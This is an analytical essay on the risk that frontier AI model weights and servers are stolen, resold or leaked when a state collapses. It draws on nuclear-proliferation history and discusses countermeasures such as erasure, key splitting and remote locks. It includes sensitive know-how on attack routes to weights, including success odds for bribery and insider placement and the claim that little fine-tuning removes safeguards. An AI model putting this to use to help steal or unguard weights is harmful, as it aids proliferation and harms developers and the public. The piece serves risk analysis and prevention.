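Newer systems are much harder to carry off. The Lenovo version of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 links 72 chips in one rack so that they work almost as a single machine. Lenovo lists its power draw as 135 kilowatts, with peaks of 155. On the same assumptions as before, running it would take about 930 litres of diesel a day. Liquid cooling removes around 90 percent of the heat, so the rack needs a pump unit, pipes and somewhere to release the heat outside.

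The chips sit in 18 trays of 29 kilograms each, and another nine trays of 17 kilograms each hold the switches that connect them. Together the trays weigh 675 kilograms. RDP's *GB300 NVL72*, a page from an Indian computer supplier, gives 1.36 tonnes for the complete rack. Someone who pulls out a single chip tray gets four powerful chips, but they won't work in an ordinary server room because the tray takes 50-volt current from a metal bar at the back of the rack and coolant from the rack's pipes.

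Anyone who can keep such a rack running in place has a great deal of computing power. Lenovo's figures imply about 13 terabytes of chip memory, and RDP's page lists 20. Either amount would easily hold the five-trillion-parameter model. The move to liquid-cooled racks therefore favours captors who can keep control of a building over those who want to take the hardware away by truck.

A trillion-parameter model could fit on one desktop machine. NVIDIA's DGX Station has 748 gigabytes of memory, and the model would take up 500 gigabytes if its weights were stored at half a byte per parameter. Engineers often store weights this way, with some loss of quality. The model would run more slowly on the desktop because much of the machine's memory is of a slower type. Such machines are kept in offices and university laboratories, which have far weaker security than data centres.

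### What the smuggling trade suggests about resale

Looters who don't want to run a model could sell the hardware. A black market for advanced AI chips already exists because the United States restricts their export to China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

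In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that they said had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips. They said workers in an American warehouse had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand. In July 2025 the Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's restricted chips reached China in three months.

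Unlike the uranium thieves, someone with a stolen AI server would have real buyers. Smugglers already have freight routes, false paperwork and customers who don't ask where a server came from. Even at a second-hand price of $130,000, a 130-kilogram server would fetch $1,000 a kilogram, many times the price of the copper that looters usually take.

The known smuggling cases are weaker evidence about looted machines than about new ones, because most of the smugglers bought new hardware through front companies and lied about where it was going. A looted server may have been in a fire, and the buyer would have to worry that its maker could disable it remotely. The price would also fall if China could buy the same chips legally, or if a collapse put thousands of servers on the market at once.

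Buyers would mostly want the older air-cooled servers, which work in almost any data centre. Some would buy individual chips as spares. Selling a complete liquid-cooled rack would require a crane or a loading dock, careful removal and a customer with the right plumbing, so only an organised crew working with the owner's technicians is likely to sell one in working order.

### How long a server lasts

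A group that keeps its server has to cope with breakdowns. The best public evidence on how often AI chips fail comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which published a log from training its Llama 3 model in 2024. In 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta put 148 of them down to faulty chips and 72 to faults in the memory attached to the chips, which makes 220 in all. The yearly rate per chip is

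220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. This is best read as an upper bound on how many chips a well-run data centre loses for good, because some faults disappear after a restart and technicians can repair others.

Eight chips together would have about 0.73 faults a year. If every fault destroyed a chip, a server would on average run for 1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months, before losing its first one. The chance that all eight still work after *t* years is

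e^(−0.73*t*)

which is 48 percent after one year, 23 percent after two and 11 percent after three. Seven chips can't quite hold the trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so without spares the group would lose the full-size version when the first chip died.

But the group has two easy ways to keep the model running longer. It can shrink the model to half a byte per parameter, so that four chips are enough. At Meta's failure rate, the server would take nearly ten years on average to fall below four working chips. Or the group can take a second server for parts. With 16 chips failing at the same rate, it would take nearly nine years on average before fewer than eight were left.

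Other parts would probably fail before then. The NVIDIA server has six power supplies and can start with three, so it can survive a few failures. Heat is a greater danger. NVIDIA specifies a room temperature of 5 to 30 °C, and spring afternoons in Khartoum are often above 40 °C for weeks. A broken air conditioner could stop the server long before its chips wore out. Dust and an unsteady generator would also push the failure rate above what Meta saw, so 9 percent is an upper bound only for a clean, cool building.

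Repairs are possible outside official channels. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing restricted NVIDIA chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. A group can keep a server going for years if it can reach such a firm, but not if war has cut it off. Liquid-cooled racks depend even more on deliveries. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site, equal to 2 percent of the order, so that it can meet its promise of next-day repair.

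### From one server to a successor model

One server can answer questions, write software and translate documents for a small organisation. It can also run several agents, which are copies of the model that work through long tasks on their own. Working memory limits how many it can run at once. If each agent needs 4 gigabytes, the server's spare 128 gigabytes can hold 32 agents.

Linked servers can run more agents than the same servers working separately. Two unconnected servers each need their own copy of the weights, so together they run 64 agents. If a fast network joins them, they can share one copy, which leaves 2,256 − 1,000 = 1,256 gigabytes, enough for 314 agents. Ten such pairs could run about 3,100 agents, using 204 kilowatts and 1,400 litres of diesel a day. The figure of 4 gigabytes per agent is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the proportional gain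 from linking servers doesn't depend on it.

An armed group that holds part of a data centre and has a few of its engineers could therefore run thousands of agents. If looters sold the same 20 servers to 20 different buyers, most of that capacity would be lost, even if every server still worked.

Training a successor is far more demanding. A common rule puts the number of calculations at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, all used for every token, and 10 trillion tokens needs

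6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ calculations

An H200 chip in real use might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, one eight-chip server would take almost 600 years to train a model that requires 6 × 10²⁵ operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 17,400 chips and 22 megawatts of power before cooling, as much as some 18,000 American homes use.

| Use | Servers | Power | Diesel per day |
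|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, or about 30 agents | 1 | 10 kW | 70 litres |
| About 3,000 agents | 20, linked in pairs | 204 kW | 1,400 litres |
| Training a successor in 100 days | About 2,200 | 22 MW | 150,000 litres |

Training also needs constant attention. Meta's cluster stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, and its engineers had built software that restarted the work almost every time. The group would also need training data and people who know how to design a model, the skill looters in earlier collapses most often lacked.

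Better methods could lower these numbers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. They also expect that developers will be able to split one training run across many sites, such as 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Local commanders could in principle pool their chips this way, but only with reliable network links between them. The efficiency gains also depend on researchers having jobs and computers, so a worldwide collapse would slow further progress.

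A group that can't train a successor can still change the model it has. Gekker and colleagues note that relatively few training examples are enough to remove a model's safeguards while leaving its abilities intact. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

In a severe collapse, running a model on a single server is the use most likely to survive, because it needs only a cool room, a generator and a regular supply of fuel. Running large numbers of agents requires a partly working data centre, or fuel deliveries that an enemy can cut off. Training would probably be possible only for a government that had captured whole data centres, their staff and the power grid.

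The model's weights can outlast all of this hardware. A group whose last server fails can keep them on a few drives, copy them to new drives every year or two, and run the model again when it finds another eight chips.

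## Which criminals, militias and states could obtain a model

A gang, a militia or almost any government could afford one AI server and the diesel to run it, so cost rules out few possible thieves. They differ more in whether they can get access to a closed model, and whether they want one enough to try when capable open models are free.

Nevo and colleagues estimated how often different attackers would succeed with each method of getting closer to a model's weights.

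| Method | Criminal syndicates and well-funded terrorists | Leading state-backed groups | Most capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Getting their own candidate hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

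These odds assume an average technology company with only basic security, so they are probably too high for OpenAI or Anthropic. They are more useful for comparing attackers. Criminals do about as well as most intelligence agencies at bribery and threats, but much worse at methods that require patience or soldiers. A collapse would make bribes cheaper and break-ins less risky, which would help criminals and militias more than it would help states.

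### Criminal groups

The criminals who dealt in stolen nuclear material in the 1990s mostly knew little about the trade. *Nuclear Smuggling Chains* (Zaitseva and Hand, 2003) studied 700 trafficking incidents and found that the middlemen police caught most often were amateurs. A butcher in St Petersburg kept enriched uranium in his refrigerator because he thought it would spoil. Police arrested six unemployed men in Lithuania after they took their caesium to a physics institute to have it valued.

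Zaitseva and Hand found no hard evidence linking large organised crime groups to nuclear smuggling, though some gangs offered to buy material. A Russian military prosecutor said that a smuggling ring had promised naval officers up to $1 million for each kilogram of highly enriched uranium. In 1999 a St Petersburg gang offered $100,000 to a specialist on a nuclear icebreaker for californium, a metal used to start reactors. By the time he had stolen it, the gang had apparently lost interest. One explanation is that gangs already earned enough from drugs and weapons and didn't want the attention that uranium would bring.

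That explanation is not very reassuring about AI models, because many gangs already steal data for money. In February 2022 Lapsus$, a group that included teenagers, said it had taken about a terabyte of files from NVIDIA, as much data as a trillion-parameter model. It demanded that NVIDIA remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, and published some of the files. It also advertised online for employees who would sell access to their companies.

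Criminals also use AI already. Bengio and colleagues say that its use in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common this is remains limited. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The criminal needed only a customer account, which Anthropic then closed.

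A developer can't cut off someone who has a copy of a model's weights, whether the weights were stolen or openly released. In 2025, researchers at New York University showed with a prototype that a small open-weight model could already run a ransomware attack, writing the attack code as it went along. A gang therefore has a good reason to steal a closed model only if it is much better at hacking than the free ones, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April 2026.

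A gang that gets such a model can use it, sell it or demand a ransom for it, and can keep using it during negotiations.

Ransom would work badly, because the owner can't check that the thieves have deleted their copies. When police seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid. The same year, the American company Change Healthcare paid $22 million after a theft of medical records, and a second gang then said it had the data and demanded more. A developer aware of these cases may refuse to pay, and one whose country has collapsed may have no money. Ransom is more likely if a war reaches one foreign data centre and leaves the company solvent.

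A model is easier for a buyer to check than uranium, which needs laboratory testing, because a gang can let a customer put questions to the model before paying. But the gang could also sell the same file to the customer's rivals, so a government that wants an exclusive advantage would pay much less for it. The gang may therefore earn more by using the model to break into banks.

### Aum Shinrikyo in Russia

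Some buyers don't care about profit. The sect Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons in Russia as the Soviet Union fell apart. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the sect began work there in 1991 and quickly built its largest branch. A Russian parliamentary committee put the sect's Russian following at 35,000, about twice the number in Japan.

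Kiyohide Hayakawa, who led the sect's efforts to arm itself, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and spent 180 days there. The sect bought a Soviet-made Mi-17 transport helicopter, which passed through Japanese customs in 1994. Hayakawa's papers contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices. The Senate staff could not tell whether these came from real negotiations. The sect also asked to meet Viktor Mikhailov, the minister whose weapons designers were going unpaid, to discuss buying a warhead, but he refused.

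The Senate staff could not confirm many of the more dramatic claims about Aum in Russia, which came from press reports and included payments to senior officials and military training. They did confirm, by visiting, that an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, belonged to the sect. Aum had money, political contacts and at least one follower inside a nuclear institute, but as far as anyone knows it obtained no nuclear material in Russia.

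Aum then made nerve gas in Japan with its own chemists. Its chemical weapons worked better than its biological ones. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary who studied the sect, explains that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". A closed model would be most useful to such a sect if it could supply some of that hands-on feel and the free models couldn't.

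A follower with access to an AI company's weights could do more for a sect than Aum's follower at the Kurchatov Institute did. But few sects have Aum's wealth, and fewer want to kill large numbers of people.

### Militias

A militia that controls a town, as the RSF did in Khartoum, doesn't have to break into a data centre there. It can post its own guards at the gate, ration the diesel for the generators and decide whether the technicians go home at night.

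An armed group's use for a frontier model is less obvious. Such a group mostly needs money, recruits and weapons, and a commander can sell the hardware to get all three immediately. Small attack drones cost about $500 each, so selling one second-hand AI server for $130,000 would pay for 260 of them. The M23 rebels in eastern Congo used a valuable site to raise money. They captured the Rubaya coltan mines in April 2024 and let the miners keep working, and United Nations experts estimated that the rebels collected at least $800,000 a month in taxes.

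A frontier model does offer hacking skill and expert advice, which are hard to buy with that money. Hacking could bring in far more than a mining tax and doesn't depend on holding territory. Islamic State recruited scientists, but a smaller rural group may have no chemist, engineer or accountant to advise it. An open-weight model already provides much of this expertise, and a commander can download one without fighting for a building.

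Militias are well placed to hold a site, but they have little reason to look for the weights and may not know about them. The greater danger is that they let in someone who knows about the weights and wants them. A foreign intelligence service could pay the commander for a day inside with the engineers, which would cost less than an armed raid and be easier to deny.

### Governments that recruited Soviet specialists

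Foreign governments quickly sought weapons and expertise in the former Soviet Union. Zaitseva and Hand report that the director of Arzamas-16, a weapons centre where staff went unpaid in 1993, said Iraq had offered $2 billion for a warhead. In October 1993, Turkish police arrested three Iranian secret service agents along with smugglers carrying 2.5 kilograms of natural uranium. In the database that Zaitseva and Hand used, Iran and Iraq are each the reported destination in ten cases and North Korea in six. Some of those reports may be guesses, since police and journalists already suspected these countries.

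Weapons experts were easier to move than warheads. In April 1991, while the Soviet Union still existed, North Koreans approached the physicist Anatoly Rubtsov at a conference in Beijing, and their embassy in Moscow then paid him to recruit others. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments* records that Rubtsov offered missile specialists $1,500 to $4,000 a month. Ten of them travelled to North Korea in August 1992 to check that the jobs were real. On 15 October, Russian police stopped 32 engineers at a Moscow airport, and in November they stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64. Most of the October group came from the design bureau that built Russia's submarine-launched missiles.

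*How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal* (Shuster, 2018) cites the Russian missile designer Yuri Solomonov, who admitted that Russian scientists had worked on North Korea's weapons in the 1990s. A former Russian deputy foreign minister told Shuster that those who went had broken no law, so the government could only try to persuade them to stay. North Koreans were still seeking weapons expertise two decades after the Soviet collapse. In 2011 Ukraine arrested two who were trying to buy designs from a missile factory in Dnipro.

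Viktor Moisa, a retired rocket scientist in the same city, thought North Korea would need many years to copy a Soviet engine on its own, but only a year and a half with a Soviet-trained team. His guess was partly a matter of pride, but it suggests that equipment is much more useful with people trained to work on it.

Iran was "particularly aggressive" in approaching former Soviet bioweapons scientists to recruit them, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994. Most of them presumably found ordinary work, and the figure does not show how many went to Iran.

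AI engineers fleeing a collapse would have better offers than the Soviet missile designers did, because they could probably find legal work in any rich country, and warhead specialists had few legal employers abroad. North Korea would struggle to compete for these engineers openly, but a wealthy government could hire a whole team without breaking any law. Governments can also coerce researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a rival country might pressure a visiting researcher from an American company to reveal secrets before letting them leave.

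### North Korean workers inside Western companies

North Korea has since begun placing its programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies. They apply under stolen or borrowed identities, and helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them switched on. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 American businesses, a scheme that brought in more than $17 million.

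Most of these workers take the jobs to earn wages for North Korea's government, but some also steal. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied companies' source code and threatened to release it unless the companies paid. That June, prosecutors said one worker had taken restricted military data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. AI also makes the scheme easier. Anthropic found North Koreans using Claude to pass technical interviews and do the work, even though they seemed unable to write code without it.

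No known case involves the weights of a frontier model, and a new remote employee shouldn't have access to them. But during a crisis, a company that has lost half its engineers may hire replacements quickly and vet them less carefully. It might also promote a worker already on staff to a position of trust simply because they still come to work.

### The Khan network

The worst known leak of nuclear technology came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who headed a laboratory. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took designs home and built Pakistan's enrichment programme around them. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

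Pakistan had not collapsed, but its governments were weak. Presidents or generals removed four elected governments between 1988 and 1999, and none of the four had real control over the nuclear laboratories. In February 2004, after the sales came to light, Khan said on television that he had acted without official approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later withdrew the confession and said the army had known, so it is still disputed how far the sales were an insider's private business and how far they were state policy.

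Khan had two advantages that Smirnov lacked. Nobody searched Khan's luggage, and he knew which governments would buy. Zaitseva and Hand noted that every known insider who stole weapons-usable material in the former Soviet Union held a junior post. They suggested that senior people might have had stronger scruples or used methods that nobody detected. The Khan case makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Khan's counterpart at an AI company would be an executive or security chief who can approve an export of the weights and explain it to everyone else.

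Libya got less from Khan's network than it had paid for, and much of its equipment was still in packing crates when it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003. The network's files spread more easily than its equipment. Swiss investigators found electronic designs for a compact warhead on computers belonging to some of Khan's partners, and nobody could establish how many copies existed. The buyer of a warhead design must still build the bomb, but someone who receives a model's weights can run them within days.

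### Why a foreign intelligence service may gain most

When Germany collapsed in 1945, the victors raced one another to seize its nuclear programme. In April an American-led mission called Alsos removed about 1,100 tonnes of uranium ore from Stassfurt, in territory about to pass to the Soviet Union. Days later the mission reached Haigerloch, which lay in the path of French troops. It took apart an experimental reactor there and detained the scientists. The Soviet Union also seized part of the programme, and in October 1946 it moved more than 2,000 German specialists east in a single operation.

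The Alsos teams succeeded because they knew what they were looking for and arrived first. An intelligence service that already follows an AI company would have the same advantages. It may know which engineers hold the access keys and where their families live, and it can offer them visas and money before a local gang learns what the building contains. It also needs to take only the model file, because its government can run the model in data centres at home.

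A friendly government could also present theft as a rescue by offering to evacuate the staff and store the weights until order returned. A frightened company might well accept. Even if the offer were sincere, the government could later return the model and keep a copy without the company knowing.

Friendly governments have been suspected of theft before. In the preface to Sokolski and Tertrais, Henry Sokolski mentions the "possible theft by Israeli agents" of at least 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Nobody has proved that Israel took it. If it did, one operation against an ally with a working government took more than twice as much weapons-usable material as all the thefts in Potter and Sokova's table for the former Soviet states combined.

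How much a government would gain from obtaining a model depends on what it already has. China's companies were already close behind, partly through distillation, so a country with plenty of chips but no leading AI developer would gain more, especially if it also hired the engineers who built the model. North Korea has fewer chips but could obviously use a model that is good at hacking, since the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

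### Insiders who copy the weights

All these groups would find it easier to obtain a model with an employee's help, and an employee may also act independently. Some employees would copy the weights to save them. During Afghanistan's civil war, a few museum and bank officials hid a collection of ancient gold in a vault at the presidential palace and kept it secret through Taliban rule until 2003. An engineer who takes a model home on a drive may have equally good intentions, but the drive would be unguarded there.

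Others would copy the weights to sell them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Over about a year, Ding had copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while setting up a company in China. He took this risk even though he worked for a rich company in a stable country. The files did not include a frontier model's weights.

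An insider could also publish the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on an internet forum. Within days, programmers were running the smaller versions on laptops. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of a top model of its time and the Mistral leak as arguably another, and neither depended on a state collapsing.

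Once a model's weights are public, it matters little who could have stolen them. A criminal, a sect and an intelligence service can all download the same file, and what they do with it depends on their hardware, skill and intentions.

A stolen model that is kept private at first can still be published later. Suppose each group that holds a copy has a 5 percent chance each year of publishing it or losing it to someone who does. With one holder, the chance of publication within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. It rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent, with five independent holders. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why a gang that sells to several customers is more dangerous than a government that keeps the file to itself.

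### Likelihood and consequence

The two rankings below assume a severe collapse in a country where a developer keeps its best unreleased model. In each column, 1 is the highest.

| Who obtains the model | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | 1 | 2 |
| Insider who saves or sells a copy | 2 | 4 |
| Insider who publishes | 3 | 1 |
| Criminal group | 4 | 5 |
| Militia | 5 | 6 |
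| Sect that wants mass killing | 6 | 3 |

Intelligence services are the most likely to obtain a model because they can use every method in RAND's table, and security specialists thought they could probably steal one even before any crisis. Insiders are the next most likely because they already have access. Presumably more of them would want to save or sell a model than give it away. Criminals would need to find such an insider, and militias would need to find one among the staff of the building they hold.

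Publication would have the largest consequences because it gives the model to everyone else in the table. A government can do more with a model than any other single holder, but it can also be deterred, and it has reason to keep the file secret. A sect like Aum would be far more dangerous than a gang with the same model, although Aum's failures with biological weapons suggest that intent is not enough. A gang would mostly use the model to expand the crimes it already commits.

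The gaps in the consequence column shrink if the stolen model is already on sale, because open-weight models would match it within months. They grow if the developer was withholding the model because of its hacking or biology abilities. If there were good evidence that such a model lets untrained people carry out laboratory work, the sect would move up to second place and publishing the weights would look much worse.

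The likelihood column rests on less evidence. A confirmed sale of frontier weights on a criminal market would move gangs above insiders who publish, because it would show that buyers exist and trust the sellers. If a militia captured a data centre and specifically demanded the keys, that would suggest that armed groups understand what they hold. It is hardest to find out whether intelligence services already have the weights. If they do, a collapse would give them little new, and the people to worry about would be current employees.

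## Whether a leak can be prevented or reversed

In March 2023 Meta tried to undo the leak of its LLaMA model by sending a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub took down a program that downloaded the weights, but people kept passing the file to one another directly. A developer can't recall a model once somebody has published it, so most measures that might help have to be taken before anyone copies the weights.

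The largest attempt to stop leaks from a collapsed state was the American Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn–Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who proposed it.

### How Nunn–Lugar worked

President George H. W. Bush signed the Nunn–Lugar law on 12 December 1991, three days before Cheney's forecast of 250 lost warheads. The programme had $400 million for its first year and paid for equipment and work that the successor states needed but could not afford.

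Some of the money made it safer to move and store weapons. Belarus received nearly 700 items of emergency equipment for accidents while warheads were being moved to Russia. Russia received about 10,000 containers for fissile material by the end of 1995 and nearly 33,000 by early 1997, along with $75 million towards a new storage building in the Chelyabinsk region. Other American money paid to repair fences and replace paper accounts with measured inventories. Security improved at sites holding 260 tonnes of fissile material.

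The programme also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would have less reason to work for Iran or North Korea. The grants came from a science centre that opened in Moscow in 1994, and about 58,000 scientists eventually took part. Small sums could help too. A memo published by the National Security Archive records $5,000 spent on lunches, dinners and mementos when Ukraine dismantled a missile and destroyed its silo in October 1996.

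### Project Sapphire

In 1994 the United States removed all of the uranium, about 600 kilograms enriched to 90 percent, stored in a warehouse at the Ulba metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The Soviet navy had wanted it for submarine fuel. It was enough for about 24 bombs, and the plant had poor records and weak security. Russian officials called the uranium waste and did not want it back.

After months of preparation, a team of 31 Americans flew in secretly, so that no other government would hear about the uranium and try to steal it. From 14 October to 11 November they worked 12 hours a day, moving the contents of 1,032 containers into 448 containers fit for transport. Trucks took these to the airport over icy roads, and American military aircraft flew them to Delaware in about 20 hours. Kazakhstan received compensation worth around $30 million, or about $50,000 per kilogram of uranium,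 including medical equipment, computers and vehicles.

### How much of the good outcome it explains

The National Security Archive writes that no Soviet warhead leaked, "much to the credit of the Nunn-Lugar initiative". The dates support only part of this claim, because the Soviet army had removed tactical weapons, the easiest to carry off, from most republics before the Nunn-Lugar law existed. The last of them left Ukraine in early May 1992, and the United States and Russia signed their main agreement on how to spend the Nunn-Lugar money that June.

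The aid also came too late for the best-known uranium thefts. Smirnov had finished stealing by September 1992. The American embassy was still reporting holes in the fence in November 1994, the month Project Sapphire ended. The science centre opened more than a year after Russian police stopped the missile engineers on their way to North Korea.

Nunn–Lugar deserves more credit for what happened later. It helped remove 3,429 strategic warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan by the end of 1996, although a Russian official thought Ukraine would have had to give up its warheads anyway as they aged. Project Sapphire is the clearest success, because nobody else was about to secure that uranium. No such team came to the institute in Sukhumi, which had about 2 kilograms of similar material. Kazakhstan had 300 times as much and, as far as anyone knows, lost none of it.

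The programme therefore mostly helped states that still had a functioning government. Kazakhstan's government could let the team in, guard the road to the airport and sign for the payment. In a war zone like Sukhumi, there would have been nobody to make such a deal with.

### Fewer copies at fewer sites

Moving warheads into fewer depots made them easier to guard, and the same should be true of model weights. But Bruno Tertrais explains in Sokolski and Tertrais that concentrating a nuclear force also makes it less likely to survive an attack. Spreading weapons out can leave them with very poor protection. In 1960 an American congressional committee found that a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was the only guard against theft of US nuclear weapons in Europe.

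A developer faces the same choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a crisis each site has a 5 percent chance of leaking the weights and a 20 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the other sites.

| Sites with a copy | Chance of at least one leak | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 40% | Practically zero |

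Two or three sites are enough to preserve the model. A fourth would raise the risk of a leak by about four percentage points and lower the risk of losing the model by only about 0.6 points. The sites should be far apart, since one war could otherwise destroy them all. But a company that withdrew to three sites would lose most of its income.

If a company removes its weights from a site while the staff there are still loyal and paid, it can check the logs and be fairly sure that nobody made a copy. If it waits until the staff have gone unpaid for a month, they may already have made several copies that will remain after the company deletes the official one.

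### Paying guards and buying things back

Paying the people who guard AI weights would work much as it does for uranium. A fund of $400 million would pay 2,000 guards, technicians and engineers $200,000 each for a year. The payments would need to go through a foreign bank, in a currency that still had value. They would also have to start quickly, so a foreign government would need a list of names and account numbers before the crisis. Pay would not deter an employee who wants to publish the weights out of conviction, and it may not deter one who already earns plenty, as when Linwei Ding copied Google's files while working there.

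Buying back stolen model weights does not work the way buying nuclear material does. When Kazakhstan sold its uranium, the buyer could weigh it, and Kazakhstan no longer had it. A thief who sells a model back can keep a copy, which is also why paying ransom for stolen data works badly.

Paying a thief monthly for as long as the model stayed off the internet would work slightly better than paying once. The thief would have a reason not to publish the model, and the owner would easily notice if they did. But the thief could still secretly sell the file to a government that would keep it private, and collect both payments. The offer would also encourage other employees to steal.

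Servers can be bought back, because a seller who hands one over no longer has it and the buyer can check its serial number. At a second-hand price of $130,000, 1,000 servers would cost $130 million. But a standing offer for looted servers would pay people to loot them. German police ran into this problem in Munich, where an offer of money for plutonium brought plutonium out of Russia. Limiting the offer to machines on a list made before the collapse, and paying less than working machines earn, would be safer.

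### Erasing the weights

A company that expects to lose a building can make the data inside unreadable by destroying the disks' encryption keys and cutting the power. It doesn't need to overwrite terabytes of data.

The developer is the obvious party to order the weights erased, because it controls the software. The cloud company can switch off or wipe the machines, but may not know which ones hold the weights. A government can sometimes require deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models built from its customers' pictures. But that order followed an investigation and a settlement, which take far longer than an army needs to reach a data centre. It is much less clear which official, if any, could order a company to erase a frontier model in an emergency.

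If another copy of the weights survives, erasing one only stops the service at that site. If the other copy is corrupt or its key is lost, the company has to train the model again. Renting 17,400 chips for 100 days at $3 an hour each costs about $125 million, not counting staff or failed attempts, and after a collapse there might be no chips to rent.

A company has reason to wait even when its own country would want it to act. Let *V* be the cost of erasing the weights, *H* the harm to everyone if they leak, and *p* the chance that they leak if the company leaves them where they are. Erasing them is worth it for society when

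*pH* > *V*

The company, though, pays only a share *s* of the harm, so it gains from erasing them only when

*psH* > *V*

A company with a reliable backup elsewhere would be willing to delete its local copy of the weights at a much lower risk of a leak. Suppose erasing the last copy costs $1 billion, a leak would do $20 billion of harm, and the company would bear a tenth of that harm. Society would want the weights erased once the chance of a leak passed 5 percent, but the company would wait until it passed 50 percent. If there is a good backup and erasing the local copy costs only $50 million in lost business, those thresholds fall to 0.25 and 2.5 percent.

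De Gaulle had the French nuclear device in Algeria detonated before the rebel generals could take it. The explosion gave France a test, though a poor one, and France could build another bomb. A company that deletes its only copy of a model's weights gets nothing in return, and whoever gave the order will look foolish if the danger passes.

The company can make the decision easier by splitting the backup's key among several people. In a method called secret sharing, the company encodes the key in a curve, such as a parabola, and gives each holder one point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can recover the key together, while two learn nothing about it. The company can then store the encrypted backup in several countries.

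The number of holders is another compromise, because adding holders makes it more likely that enough survive but also gives a thief more people to bribe. If each holder has a 30 percent chance of being dead or unreachable, the chance that fewer than three remain is 16 percent with five holders and 3 percent with seven. If each has a 5 percent chance of selling out, the chance that at least three do so rises from about 0.1 percent with five holders to 0.4 percent with seven. Seven therefore seem better than five, although these figures treat the holders' fates as independent, and a disaster that reaches one may well reach the others.

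### Locking machines from afar

An owner who can't reach a machine may still be able to disable it. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, sending out its position all the way. The thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters when they got there because someone had locked them remotely.

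The story comes mainly from one unnamed businessman, but DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer, said its stolen machines had been locked. The thieves may have got round the locks, since the businessman had heard that they had found consultants to help. They could also sell the machines for parts even if the locks held. According to DW, some American farmers had been using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get round the company's limits on repairs, so some people knew how to break such locks.

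Chip factories may have similar protection. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The sources also said the machines need so much upkeep that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML and its customer TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, declined to comment.

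In a collapse, the need for parts is probably a more dependable protection than a shut-off command. A command has to reach the machine, and an invader who cuts the cables first may keep it running. Worn parts stop the machine without a command. In January 1992, according to an American cable published by the National Security Archive, Yeltsin told the US secretary of state that Russia might use a similar method to disable missiles in the other former Soviet republics, by swapping a small component during routine maintenance.

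AI servers need less upkeep than ASML's machines and can run for a year or more without the maker's help. In August 2025 NVIDIA said that its chips contained no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could misuse such switches. A remote lock is therefore unlikely to stop a looter from using an ordinary server of that generation.

### Chips that prove where they are or need a licence

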